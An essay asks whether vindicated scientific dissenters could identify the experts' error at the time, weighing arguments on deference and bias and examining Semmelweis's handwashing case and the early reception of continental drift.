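# Vindicated scientific dissent: whether the dissenters could name the experts' error in advance

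## What an error theory is and how to test one

Scientific dissent is vindicated when a minority rejects what the experts of the day believe and the experts later adopt the minority's view. Obstetricians took up handwashing decades after a colleague had urged it on them. Geologists mocked the idea that continents move and later built their subject on it. Other examples are the doctors who blamed stomach ulcers on a bacterium, the critics of the risk models that banks used before the 2008 crash, and the scientists who argued in 2020 that COVID-19 spreads through the air. People who disagree with experts now, for example about the dangers of artificial intelligence, often cite these cases. Identifying the experts' mistake is harder than being right, and how much these cases support today's dissenters depends partly on whether the earlier ones could do it at the time.

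Two imaginary physicists in about 1930 both reject the accepted value for the electron's charge, which Robert Millikan had calculated from the movement of tiny oil drops through air. One says the experts are wrong because her own measurements give a higher figure. The other says they are wrong because Millikan used too low a value for the viscosity of air, which affects the drag on a falling drop. Both are right about the electron, and Millikan's viscosity figure was in fact too low, which made his value for the charge slightly low. Someone who knows no physics can only weigh the first physicist's word against everyone else's. But anyone could test the second physicist's explanation by asking a laboratory with no stake in the electron to measure the viscosity of air again.

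The complaint about viscosity is an error theory, which is an explanation of why the experts are mistaken, as distinct from the evidence that they are. (Philosophers of ethics use the same phrase for an unrelated view about moral claims.) The expert consensus is the view that most people trained and active in a field hold at a given time and place. A dissenter is anyone, inside or outside the field, who rejects that consensus. Vindication is the field's later acceptance of the dissenter's main claim, even if other parts of the dissenter's theory were false. Dissenters can therefore be vindicated even if their error theory was bad or they had none.

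The definition of consensus leaves open who belongs to the field, and that choice can determine what the consensus is. In a public discussion in 2018, Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka applied the definition to the existence of God. Most people in the world believe in God, philosophers lean towards atheism, and philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the arguments, lean towards theism, at least in the United States. Lewis, who thinks people should defer to experts far more than they do, admitted that anyone can gerrymander the expert class to get the answer they wanted. Historical cases are easier in this respect, because the relevant field is the one that later changed its mind.

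### The demand for an error theory

Lewis, a former doctor who went on to study catastrophic biological risks, had set out the case for deference in 2017. He defended a strong form of epistemic modesty, the policy of basing one's beliefs on the views of experts and equals rather than on one's own reading of the arguments. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally able and have discussed the same evidence about a tree. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. A bystander who knew only this would have no reason to favour either and would say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, because they know they are equals and have no better grounds than the bystander for deciding who is mistaken. Adam can't justify moving back towards 80% by citing his close look at the leaves, because his original estimate already took them into account and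 he would be counting them twice. Lewis thinks the case for deference is even stronger when the other person is an expert, and that one should then adopt the expert's view without adjusting it towards one's own.

An error theory is the obvious way to break the symmetry between dissenters and experts, since a person who can show why the experts went wrong need not move partway toward their view. Lewis agreed that experts do go wrong, but he asked anyone who explains away their views, "How are you better?", and described four ways of failing to answer.

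A fault in the experts may affect only one of their advantages over the critic. Economists may forecast badly, but a critic with no forecasting record is at best level with them on that point and still knows less economics. The critic may also share the fault. If ideology biases professional economists, it presumably biases amateurs too. Even a fault that only the experts have can leave them more reliable than the critic. Drug companies slant their research, but favourable evidence is easier to produce for a drug that works, so their results still lean towards the truth and may beat a well-read layman's guesses. Finally, a critic who does outdo the official experts may have others to answer. Someone who discredits professional philosophers on consciousness still has to face the able people outside universities who have thought about it for years, and if they do not share the critic's confidence,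 the critic has to explain their error too. Lewis added that such debunkings have a poor record, and that most crackpots have a "persecution narrative" to explain their neglect.

The argument is strong against error theories that disparage the experts in general. It is weaker against the physicist with the viscosity figure, who can admit that he is no better than Millikan and still maintain that the number is wrong. For claims like his, which rest on evidence the experts lack or have overlooked, Lewis advised publishing the evidence and seeing whether the experts change their minds. If they hardly do, he said, the dissenter should conclude that the evidence was weaker than it looked. In cases of vindicated dissent, however, the experts at first did not change their minds, so a dissenter who followed this advice would have given up a true belief. Lewis accepted this consequence. He argued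 that mavericks are wrong more often than they are right, so a policy of deference does better overall. That is a claim about base rates (the share of all dissenters of a given kind who turn out to be right), and it needs evidence of its own.

### Seeing failure from outside

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI and decision theory, published *Inadequate Equilibria* in the same year, largely as an attack on modesty. His model is the stock market, where nobody should expect to spot that Microsoft's shares are 5% too cheap, because thousands of well-paid people are looking for that mistake and can make money by correcting it. Other institutions lack this way of correcting mistakes. One committee controls Japan's money supply. Its members earned no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who thought their policy too tight could not profit by correcting it. A mistake there could last for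 years, and Yudkowsky did not think it presumptuous to believe the economics bloggers who said that one had.

Scattered Thoughts' *notes on inadequate equilibria* (2017), a reader's summary, lists three sources of failure from the book *Inadequate Equilibria*. The people who decide may not benefit from deciding well, as in Japan. One side may know more than the other, as in a used-car market where only the seller knows which cars are bad. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that no one can profitably leave on their own. In his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that dissent makes sense in these conditions because even insiders who know the critic is right may find it hard to act on that.

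Aaronson's point also marks a limit, because if the insiders know better, the institution is wrong but the expert consensus may be fine. Yudkowsky took his view of Japanese monetary policy from the economist Scott Sumner, and other prominent economists, including Ben Bernanke, had published similar criticisms. He was disagreeing with a committee, and a good part of the profession was on his side. He acknowledges this in the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World* (Yudkowsky, 2017), where he argues that choosing the right side in a dispute between experts takes far less work than adding something to a healthy field, much as picking the likely winner among four runners is easier than winning a fifty-kilometre race.

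His kind of explanation also falls short of the physicist's because bad incentives can explain how a mistake survives without identifying the mistake or showing that there is one. Yudkowsky knew this danger, and his chapter has a good example of how to guard against it. Infants in the United States were dying of liver damage while a safer intravenous feed, Omegaven, was illegal to sell across state lines. A cynic could explain this by supposing that parents do not care much about newborn babies. That theory implies that few parents would go to great lengths for them, which anyone could check. It failed that test, because some parents drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven from a hospital in Boston.

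He also recorded one that he got wrong. Polemics against string theory had given him the impression that theoretical physics was in poor shape, so he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson. They had by then ruled out 90% of its possible mass range, and they later found it in the remaining 10%.

Yudkowsky's main example of outsiders correctly spotting an expert error has not held up well. He wrote that when the Bank of Japan began printing money on a large scale in 2013, real growth reached 2.3% after a falling trend, and he put the cost of the old policy in the trillions of dollars. Matthew Barnett checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). He found that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the slump of the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and he saw no clear change of trend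 afterwards. Sumner replied that the new policy had helped, citing share prices and unemployment, but he thought "trillions" was excessive. Barnett did not think the Bank had been wrong to print more money. The bloggers may well have been right about the direction of policy, but the growth turnaround that the book repeatedly cites as confirmation did not happen as described. Yudkowsky still has a good argument that some institutions can stay wrong for a long time, but he has weaker evidence that outsiders can tell which ones are wrong.

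### Five kinds of error theory

Error theories differ in where they put the fault, and five kinds cover the cases in this history.

- Faulty data: the experts reason well from a wrong number, as Millikan did from his figure for air.
- A false background assumption: astronomers who thought space travel infeasible had calculated the necessary acceleration correctly and took it for granted that nothing could produce it.
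- A rule of method applied too strictly: a doctor waves away a striking recovery as "just an anecdote" when nobody has any other data.
- Incentives: researchers on an oil company's payroll play down climate change.
- Deference or status: a nurse sees that the doctor is making a mistake and says nothing, because he is the doctor.

A dispute over faulty data, an assumption or a rule of method is about the subject, and somebody can investigate it. Theories about incentives and status are about the people, and they are much easier to produce. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), examines when one is justified in calling an opponent biased. Ballantyne rejects the tempting argument that if I am right and my opponent is as clever and well informed as I am, bias must explain our disagreement. The same argument works equally well against everybody,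 including people who know far more than oneself. His colleague David Christensen insists on a reason independent of the disputed question, and gives the example of a school music contest. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man in the next seat thinks the reverse. If you then learn that he is Aksel's father, you may discount his opinion for a reason that doesn't depend on your own view of the playing.

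Ballantyne points out that the father might judge such contests for a living and have trained himself to resist favouritism, in which case the family tie would not be enough to show that he is biased. A sound charge of bias therefore has three parts, though most accusations against experts include only the first two: some factor tends to distort judgements of this kind, the factor applies to this person, and nothing one knows of counteracts it.

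Accusers are also badly placed to judge whether they are less biased than the people they accuse. Psychologists whose work Ballantyne reviews find that people judge bias in others from behaviour and in themselves by introspection, which does not detect it. In one survey, 94% of college teachers rated their own work above average. Ballantyne compares the accuser to a pilot at high altitude. Lack of oxygen ruins a pilot's reasoning without the pilot feeling it, so a pilot needs a meter and cannot rely on feeling alert. In *Contrarian Excuses*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson likewise argues that one can name at least as many biases that plausibly afflict contrarians as afflict the standard experts.

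None of this makes incentive and status theories false. Hanson has described the conditions in which they favour the dissenter. Academics in some fields use more mathematics than the work needs because their colleagues' respect depends on it, and each would lose by stopping alone. *Best Case Contrarians* compares them to salmon, which must all struggle up a dangerous river because that is where the mates are. A salmon that proposes to breed at the river mouth may have seen the trap clearly, perhaps because it is young and has little invested in the old arrangement, or it may be a weak swimmer. A listener can't tell which from the proposal, since both would make the same one.

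### Three questions for every case

The same three tests apply to each case. Did the dissenters name an error before the field had settled the matter? Was it the error the experts had actually made? Could an outsider have checked it then?

Only later generations can answer the question about the real error with any confidence, because they know what the field eventually concluded. A layman in the middle of the dispute can still check whether the dissenter has committed to a definite mistake, and ask whether someone without a stake in the outcome could examine it. Sumner suggested a useful first step in Econlib in March 2022. People sometimes send him articles that dispute the mainstream view of climate change, and he wrote that he would think better of the senders if they also explained why climatologists reject the argument and why that rejection fails. A dissenter who cannot state the experts'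 reasons cannot know which of those reasons contains the mistake.

Requiring dates guards against hindsight. Historians explain the experts' error after learning the answer, and so do vindicated dissenters when they write their memoirs. Any group of experts is somewhat vain, somewhat overworked, attached to its teachers and reliant on a few old measurements. Once we know the group was wrong, one of these facts will look like the cause. If it had been right, the same facts would have been true, but nobody would have mentioned them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's chapter who reads military history gave an example of how such explanations get revised. Popular accounts of the Battle of Britain treat the German switch to night bombing in 1940 as a fatal blunder, but fuller scholarship finds that heavy aircraft losses forced it. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake about Japan. He believed that events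 had proved him right and interpreted the growth figures accordingly.

Only dated statements on record at the time count here, whether in a paper, letter, lecture or testimony. This rule is a little unfair to dissenters, some of whom surely said in private what they did not publish. But erring in this direction is safer, because outsiders at the time could not have used private remarks either.

### How far an error theory should move an outsider

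Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put the difference between the two physicists into numbers. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a given dissenter is right, and the evidence is some feature of that dissenter's error theory.

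The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 50 dissenters are wrong for every one who is right, so a dissenter has about a 2% chance of being right before we consider any evidence. Suppose too that 80% of right dissenters offer some error theory, and that 40% of wrong ones do. Among 5,100 dissenters, 100 are right and 80 of those offer an error theory, while 5,000 are wrong and 2,000 of those offer one. So 80 of the 2,080 dissenters who offer an error theory are right, or about 4%. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 40 = 2, which doubles the odds from 1:50 to 1:25.

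Now suppose that the dissenter has named a specific error, and that somebody independent has checked it and confirmed it. Say that this happens for 40% of right dissenters and 2% of wrong ones. The ratio is 40 ÷ 2 = 20, and the odds become 20 to 50, or about 29%. The dissenter is still more likely wrong than right. But the chance has risen from one in fifty-one to two in seven, and at two in seven most people would want the question looked into at some expense. (The ratio of 20 replaces the earlier 2. Anyone who has a confirmed error has also offered an error theory, and multiplying the two together would count the same evidence twice.)

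The lack of a confirmed error is weak evidence against a dissenter who was already unlikely to be right, and it changes the odds less than a confirmed error does. Under the same invented figures, 60% of right dissenters and 98% of wrong ones have no confirmed error to show, so learning that a dissenter has none lowers the chance of being right only from about 2% to about 1.2%.

A confirmed error is strong evidence for a dissenter almost entirely because wrong dissenters are taken to produce one only 2% of the time. If the true rate were 10%, the ratio would fall to 4 and the chance that the dissenter is right to about 7%. The rate could easily be that high if checkers are careless about what they confirm, because any large body of research contains real mistakes and a determined opponent will find some. Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air mattered because correcting it changed the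 calculated charge of the electron. A dissenter may just as well find a real error whose correction leaves the experts' conclusion unchanged. Checkers therefore have to establish both that the mistake exists and that correcting it changes the conclusion, and the ratio of 20 applies only when both are true.

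## Handwashing and childbed fever, 1847 to the 1880s

Childbed fever, now called puerperal sepsis, is a bacterial infection that enters through the womb or birth canal around the time of delivery and can spread into the blood. In the first half of the nineteenth century it killed many women in Europe's maternity hospitals, usually within days of the birth. Most physicians on the Continent blamed "epidemic influences", meaning changes in the air, the heavens and the earth that could affect a whole region and make women ill after childbirth. Ignaz Semmelweis pointed out that nobody had exactly defined these changes (translated in Sinclair, 1909, *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*). But the theory fit some of the facts, because the disease came in waves and was worst in winter.

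Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, name two doctors who thought before Semmelweis that midwives and doctors passed the disease on: Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen in 1795 and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843. Many British doctors accepted early that it was contagious, though Hugh Hodge, professor of obstetrics at the University of Pennsylvania, was still lecturing against the idea in 1852. Semmelweis therefore faced the expert consensus of Vienna, Prague, Paris and the German universities, and his claim would have surprised a doctor in Edinburgh less.

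### Two clinics under one roof

Semmelweis, a 28-year-old Hungarian doctor, became assistant physician at the maternity hospital in Vienna in July 1846. His book *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861) begins by describing how the hospital worked. The hospital treated women free of charge in two clinics. From October 1840, an imperial decree sent all the male medical students to Clinic 1 and all the student midwives to Clinic 2. Which clinic a patient went to depended on when she arrived. Clinic 1 took every woman who arrived between four o'clock on Monday afternoon and four on Tuesday, Clinic 2 took the next 24 hours, and they continued alternating, with a double shift for Clinic 1 at the weekend.

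This came close to assigning patients at random. From 1841 to 1846, Clinic 1 lost 1,989 of 20,042 women (9.9%), and Clinic 2 lost 691 of 17,791 (3.9%). The true gap was wider because in bad months Clinic 1 sent sick women to other wards of the General Hospital, which counted their deaths in its own figures instead of the clinic's.

Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who visited in 1847, lists fresh linen, whitewash and fumigation among the many remedies the staff tried (*Prophylactic measures employed at the Vienna General Hospital*, 1849). He also reports that the two clinics once exchanged wards, and that the deaths moved with Clinic 1 to its new rooms. Semmelweis asked the priest who brought the last sacrament to stop ringing his bell on the way through the wards, in case fear of it was killing the women. He also had women give birth on their sides, only because Clinic 2 did so.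 Neither change helped.

He had also noticed things he couldn't explain. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital seldom fell ill, and neither did women who delivered prematurely. In Clinic 1, women whose first stage of labour lasted a day or more almost always died, but in Clinic 2 a long labour was no more dangerous than a short one.

In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, died after a student pricked his finger with the knife during an autopsy. The autopsy on Kolletschka found inflamed lymph vessels and veins and inflammation of the membranes around the lungs, heart, bowels and brain. Semmelweis had seen the same in hundreds of dead mothers and in their newborn babies. He concluded that they had all died of one disease, and that it must have one cause. In Kolletschka's case the cause was known to be matter from a corpse, which the knife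 had carried into his blood.

Semmelweis then asked how such matter could reach a woman in labour. The doctors and students of Clinic 1 dissected corpses and afterwards examined the women by hand. Their hands still smelled after washing, so soap did not remove everything. The student midwives did not attend autopsies. This explained the patterns that had puzzled him. Nobody examined women who had delivered in the street, because they were of no use for teaching, and students seldom examined the premature cases. A woman whose first stage of labour lasted three days might be examined 30 times. The winter peak also made sense, because more students attended then and they practised surgery on corpses before the afternoon ward round, not after it as they did in the summer heat. The theory also accounted for the hospital's history. From 1784 to 1822 it typically lost under 1% of its patients. It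 introduced dissection for teaching in 1823, and by 1842 the figure had reached 12.1%.

In the middle of May 1847 Semmelweis made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before entering the labour room.

### The fall before the washing

Stang and colleagues went back to the various editions of the figures, corrected the discrepancies and recalculated mortality in Clinic 1.

| Period | Conditions in Clinic 1 | Deaths / women | Mortality |
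|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | No chlorine washing | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | No chlorine washing, Breit as assistant | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | No chlorine washing, Semmelweis back as assistant | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Washing begins in mid-month | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Chlorine washing | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

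Semmelweis became famous for the result in the last row, but the second row shows that mortality had already fallen by more than half while everyone was still using soap. A critic could therefore argue that the epidemic was dying out anyway and that chlorine got the credit.

Semmelweis answered that the person in charge had changed. His predecessor, Dr Breit, had returned to the assistant's post from late October 1846 until March 1847. Breit and his students rarely went near the autopsy room, while Semmelweis went there constantly. By his own account, mortality fell when he left and rose sharply in April because he had come back. He wrote that he had examined corpses "to an extent equaled by few other obstetricians" and that only God knew how many women had died because of him.

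April fits this explanation well, and Josef Skoda, a professor at the medical school who supported Semmelweis, included it in a lecture as early as October 1849. But it was still an explanation after the event, based on what people remembered of Breit's habits. The hospital had also halved the number of medical students, suspecting that they handled the women roughly. Mortality dropped at once but was back to its old level about three months later. Fewer students meant fewer dirty hands, so this is also compatible with Semmelweis's theory, but the two influences would have been hard to tell apart.

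The comparison with Clinic 2 is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory. In 1848, the first full year of washing, Clinic 1 lost 45 of 3,556 women (1.27%) and Clinic 2 lost 43 of 3,219 (1.33%), which closed a gap that had lasted since 1840. Some of the improvement had another source, since mortality also fell in Clinic 2, which had not adopted the washing. Compared with the average for 1841 to 1846, mortality fell by about 8.7 percentage points in Clinic 1 and 2.5 in Clinic 2, so the washing could account for roughly 6 points. Newborn mortality fell from 7.6% before the washing to 4.2% in 1848 in Clinic 1, and from 3.8% to 3.2% in Clinic 2.

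Semmelweis sometimes overstated his results. He wrote that mortality in Clinic 1 was already below that of Clinic 2 in the last seven months of 1847. But by his own numbers, Clinic 1 lost 56 of 1,841 women in those months, while Clinic 2, with about as many patients, lost only 32 in the whole year.

Stang and colleagues considered other possible sources of bias in the result. Healthier women may have timed their arrival to avoid Clinic 1, which had a terrible reputation. This cannot be ruled out, because nobody recorded the patients' health on admission. Transfers of sick women to other wards cannot explain the fall in mortality. To hide mortality as high as that of 1846, Clinic 1 would have had to transfer another 360 dying women in 1848, and according to Semmelweis it had stopped such transfers.

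### Why the experts were not persuaded

Historians and philosophers have disagreed about why this evidence did not persuade Semmelweis's contemporaries. One explanation is that the critics thought it showed only a coincidence. Rates of childbed fever had always risen and fallen, so a fall after handwashing began did not prove that handwashing had caused it. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, think this was the main objection and translated two French documents to support their view.

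Wieger's article of April 1849 printed the yearly deaths in Clinic 1, which fell from 459 in 1846 to 45 in 1848. Wieger asked why the spirit of the epidemic had chosen June 1847 to leave a clinic it had haunted for as long as anyone could remember. The *Gazette médicale de Paris* printed a reply in 1850, in which its editors said that the fall could have a separate cause and asked who was not familiar with "the singular and capricious fluctuations of epidemics". They added that midwives handled corpses too, if less often, and that a difference in the number of autopsies could hardly produce such a difference in deaths. Johann Klein, Semmelweis's chief, also put the fall down to chance. Even a friendly reporter, Hermann Schwartz of Kiel, wrote in December 1849 that one could say the fall came "after" the handwashing but did not yet dare to say with certainty that it came "because of" it.

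The objection was reasonable given the figures the Paris editors had. Wieger gave no monthly numbers and no series for Clinic 2. His one comparison was a year when 600 women died in Clinic 1 and 32 in Clinic 2. No year in the hospital's tables looks like that, and his own table never goes above 521. The editors used the 32 to argue that the epidemic had evidently let up before. The objection is much weaker against the full record. For chance to explain that record, mortality in Clinic 1 would have had to stay at two and a half times that of Clinic 2 for six years, then match it from the moment the washing took hold.

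Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, agree that physicians appealed to chance, but they blame haste and professional rank. In December 1847 Ferdinand von Hebra, an ally of Semmelweis, announced the discovery in the journal of the Vienna physicians and asked the heads of other maternity hospitals whether they could confirm it. After a bad autumn, mortality for the seven months of washing stood at 3.04%. Semmelweis's book puts the figure for the five months before at 5.6%, a difference that Klein could dismiss. Lynøe and colleagues found that the book gives 912 births for February 1847 where the number must have been 312, and that the correct five-month figure is 7.8%. They argue that if Hebra had waited a year, he could have reported 1.27%.

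The dates are a problem for this account. The misprint is in an 1861 book, so it can't have misled Klein in 1847 unless the hospital's own records contained it. Wieger did publish the 1.27% in 1849, and the Paris editors read it and were not persuaded. Kadar and Croft add that Hebra's notice used different numbers, 18% before the washing and 2.45% after it, and that the 18% came from April and May alone. Klein ran the clinic and presumably knew how few women had died that winter, so he had good reason to distrust the comparison.

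Lynøe and colleagues' claims about rank and blame have better support. A professor who accepted the theory had to accept that he and his students had killed a great many of their patients and that midwives were safer. Carter and Carter write in *Resorption Fever* that after Skoda's lecture two Prague obstetricians, Friedrich Wilhelm Scanzoni and Bernhard Seyfert, were outraged at the suggestion that carelessness caused the fever in their clinic.

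Semmelweis's argument also had a gap. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, points out that the trial showed that washing worked, but not that matter from corpses caused the disease. Traces of chlorine on the doctors' fingers might have been curing the women, which would also have fit the results. Semmelweis tried to close the gap in 1849 by putting pus and similar fluids into the wombs of rabbits, and most of the rabbits died with changes like those of childbed fever. Skoda had said that if such experiments succeeded, the other inquiries would matter less. But Semmelweis used large doses on nine animals, changed his method as he went and apparently had no untreated rabbits for comparison. Scanzoni replied that such crude treatment would naturally poison a rabbit. Professor Levy of Copenhagen doubted that the trace of matter under a fingernail could kill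 anyone. Kadar and Croft disagree with Scholl about the purpose of the experiments. They think Semmelweis did them to answer the charge of coincidence. Either way, the lack of a mechanism can't have been decisive against Semmelweis on its own, because the atmospheric theory did not have one either.

The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki sees no puzzle in the rejection of Semmelweis. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that he was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have admired. According to Kadar and Croft, Tulodziecki attributes the rejection to his having twice before announced the one true cause and then changed it. They reply that he never published a theory that blamed corpses alone. Hebra's notice mentioned other sources, and Wieger described a midwife who infected many women with a single dirty sponge.

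Kadar and Croft are right about what critics could have read, but inside the clinic Semmelweis did change his mind, according to his own book. At first he thought that one chlorine wash at the door was enough. In October 1847 the doctors began their rounds with a woman who had a discharging cancer of the womb, washed with soap afterwards, and went on to the others. Eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. He extended the washing rule to every examination, and his theory from corpses to any decaying animal matter. In November, when more deaths followed the case of a patient with a festering knee, he decided that the air of a room could carry the matter too. He learned each of these things within weeks, so his changes of mind are little evidence of bad reasoning.

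His insistence on a single cause is easier to criticise. Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory*, quotes him as saying that English doctors thought childbed fever could have several causes, while he assumed one, decaying matter, in every case. By 1861 he had made this cause part of the definition of the disease. If no outside source turned up, the matter must, by that definition, have formed in the woman's own body, so no case could count against him. One critic called the theory a verbal trick.

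Semmelweis lost his post in March 1849 and was succeeded by Carl Braun, who opposed him for decades. Many writers have held that the washing then lapsed and mortality rose, including Noakes and colleagues (2008) in *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on*. Jadraque and Carter (2017) checked the monthly figures in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus*. From April 1849 to December 1853 Clinic 1 had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's rate. A return to the level of 1846 would have meant about 2,208. Mortality did reach 9.1% in 1854, just after the years they studied. Braun said that he enforced the washing strictly, and he forbade students who had touched a corpse to examine women on the same day. But he refused to believe that infection from corpses was the only cause of childbed fever, and his textbook listed it 28th of 30 possible causes.

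Politics made things worse, because Klein's younger faculty rivals used Semmelweis's success against Klein during the upheavals of 1848. Semmelweis's manners probably mattered less at that stage. Colleagues from those years remembered him as genial, and Jadraque and Carter think it unlikely that arrogance contributed significantly to the rejection. The documents best support a mixture of two explanations. Critics suspected early on, with some reason, that his results were a coincidence, and their resistance to the idea of a single cause lasted longer.

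### What Semmelweis said was wrong with the experts

Semmelweis's explanation of the experts' error has two parts, one about the air and one about the professors. In the first, he identifies a false background assumption, that childbed fever comes from conditions affecting a whole region. Sinclair translates the argument at length. The two clinics were under the same roof and shared an ante-room, so if the atmosphere caused the deaths, it would have had to alternate between deadly and harmless every 24 hours, for years, in step with the admission timetable. When the fever raged in the hospital, there was hardly a case in the city, whereas cholera struck both. Doctors ended outbreaks of the fever by closing the hospital and sending women elsewhere to give birth, but nobody would fight cholera by closing the cholera hospital. The fever also occurred in every season and climate.

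Scholl notes that someone who blamed the atmosphere could still explain why the two clinics differed. Eduard Lumpe, who had worked at the hospital, wrote in 1845 that mortality in Clinic 1 sometimes reached four or five times that of Clinic 2, and he took this as proof that something bad in the local air was acting together with the general influences. The clinics' shared roof does not refute this explanation, but the exchange of wards largely does, because the deaths moved with the students and not with the rooms. Semmelweis also used ten tables to argue that crowding had no effect on mortality. He seems to have been wrong, since Stang and colleagues find that mortality was somewhat higher in crowded months during the periods with reliable records.

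Semmelweis's criticism of the professors starts mildly in his 1861 book, where he wrote that believers in epidemics "entrench themselves" behind the idea that the disease is unavoidable, disown responsibility for the deaths and do nothing to prevent them. This explanation is plausible given the reaction in Prague, but having an incentive to hold a belief doesn't make the belief wrong. The incentive also didn't determine what every doctor believed. Semmelweis had handled more corpses than most doctors and had more deaths to answer for, yet he accepted that doctors spread the disease.

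Semmelweis's open letters of 1861 and 1862 are much harsher. He told Joseph Späth, a professor in Vienna, that at least 1,924 women had died there of avoidable infection in ten years and that Späth had taken part in this "massacre". He called the practitioners of Würzburg ignoramuses and blamed the professors who had taught them. He wrote to Scanzoni, by then professor there, that if he went on teaching the epidemic theory without first answering him, "I denounce you before God and the world as a murderer". Eduard von Siebold of Göttingen, an old friend, also got an open letter, though he had written only that the theory had merit and had been of great practical value in Vienna, but made infection from corpses the sole cause. Semmelweis told him that no one had died from doctors' long ignorance of the circulation of the blood, but that ignorance of the cause of childbed fever did kill. Sinclair,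 who admired Semmelweis, found nothing new about the disease in these letters and "more emotion than ratiocination".

The accusations were also inaccurate. Semmelweis attacked Braun along with the others, although Braun's clinic had kept up the washing with good results. A layman reading the letters would have learned that Semmelweis was furious but nothing about whether air or hands caused the fever.

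### Pasteur, Lister and the three tests

The book did not persuade the profession. In September 1861, at a meeting of German scientists and doctors in Speyer, the pathologist Rudolf Virchow opposed the theory. Sinclair names only one firm supporter, Professor Lange of Heidelberg, who reported that fever epidemics had vanished from his clinic since he had adopted chlorine. According to a 1982 article in *Orvostörténeti közlemények 97-99*, a Hungarian journal of medical history, most publications on the disease between 1860 and 1865 still treated the atmosphere as the main cause of its epidemics. The same article reports that Späth later conceded that Semmelweis had been right. Semmelweis died in an asylum in 1865, aged 47, after attendants beat him.

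The change came from surgery and the laboratory. Around 1870 the British surgeon Joseph Lister was reducing deaths after operations by spraying antiseptic into the air above the wound. Lynøe and colleagues think that surgeons took up the spray quickly partly because it suited the old belief in bad air and did not imply that anyone's hands were to blame. Lerner notes in *Searching for Semmelweis* that Lister said Semmelweis had not influenced him. In the late 1870s Louis Pasteur grew streptococcus bacteria from the blood of a woman with childbed fever. Medicine had adopted the germ theory by about 1880, and *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis* (Kadar, 2019) dates the vindication from then.

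Semmelweis does well on the first of the three tests, whether the dissenter named an error before the field had settled the matter. Hebra published Semmelweis's claim about hands in December 1847, and Wieger was ridiculing the idea of an "epidemic spirit" in 1849. Semmelweis's full argument against atmospheric causes appeared in 1861, almost twenty years before the field settled the question.

The error Semmelweis named was also the real one, or most of it, because the experts had taken a preventable infection for an act of nature. He was wrong about what the hands carried, since decaying matter does harm through the living bacteria in it. His claim of a single cause was closer to the later view than Braun's list of 30 causes, because childbed fever does not occur without bacteria, although other factors determine who falls ill. In the 1850s he had no evidence that could have established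 a single cause, and his critics were entitled to doubt it. His explanation of the experts' motives was at best half true. People with rejected theories have invoked his name ever since, usually to cite his persecution and seldom to cite the evidence from the admission timetable.

Unusually, an outsider could have checked the argument at the time. It took no medical knowledge to see that two clinics in one building admitted patients on alternate days and that one lost far more women than the other. Lumpe had published this difference before Semmelweis arrived. Anyone willing to try chlorine could repeat the trial, and Hebra invited other hospitals to do so. Whether deaths in Clinic 1 followed the dissections was in doubt, but that could be checked too. While Semmelweis was still in his post, Skoda proposed a commission to tabulate births and deaths month by month, list which assistants and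 students had served when, and compare this with their work in the autopsy room. The comparison would have tested the story about Breit's winter. The faculty agreed, but left Klein off the commission. He protested, the ministry stepped in, and the commission never began its work.

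## Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

Unlike Semmelweis's opponents, who had a theory they trusted, geologists around 1912 had two contradictory accounts of how the continents came to be where they are, and the older theory beneath both had just collapsed. That year Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Most geologists in the United States rejected the idea for almost fifty years, and then most of them accepted it in little more than ten. Wegener was right about his main claim but wrong about several others, including some of those an outsider could most easily have checked.

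### Two theories that could not both be true

Most nineteenth-century geologists believed that the Earth had begun hot and was shrinking as it cooled, which wrinkled its crust into mountains like the skin of a drying apple. In Austria, Eduard Suess added that parts of the crust had collapsed to make the oceans, and that ocean floor and dry land could change places. This helped explain why India, Africa and South America have many of the same fossil plants and animals. Suess thought that one great continent, Gondwanaland, had once joined them and that parts of it had sunk. In America, James Dwight Dana taught that the continents and oceans had formed early and had kept their places ever since.

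Three discoveries then discredited the theory that the Earth was shrinking, as the historian Naomi Oreskes recounts in *Continental Drift*. Physicists found that radioactive minerals give off heat inside the Earth, so it might not be cooling much. Geologists who mapped the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles. Gravity surveys showed that a shortage of mass beneath mountains balances the mass above, which means that the continents float on denser rock, a principle called isostasy.

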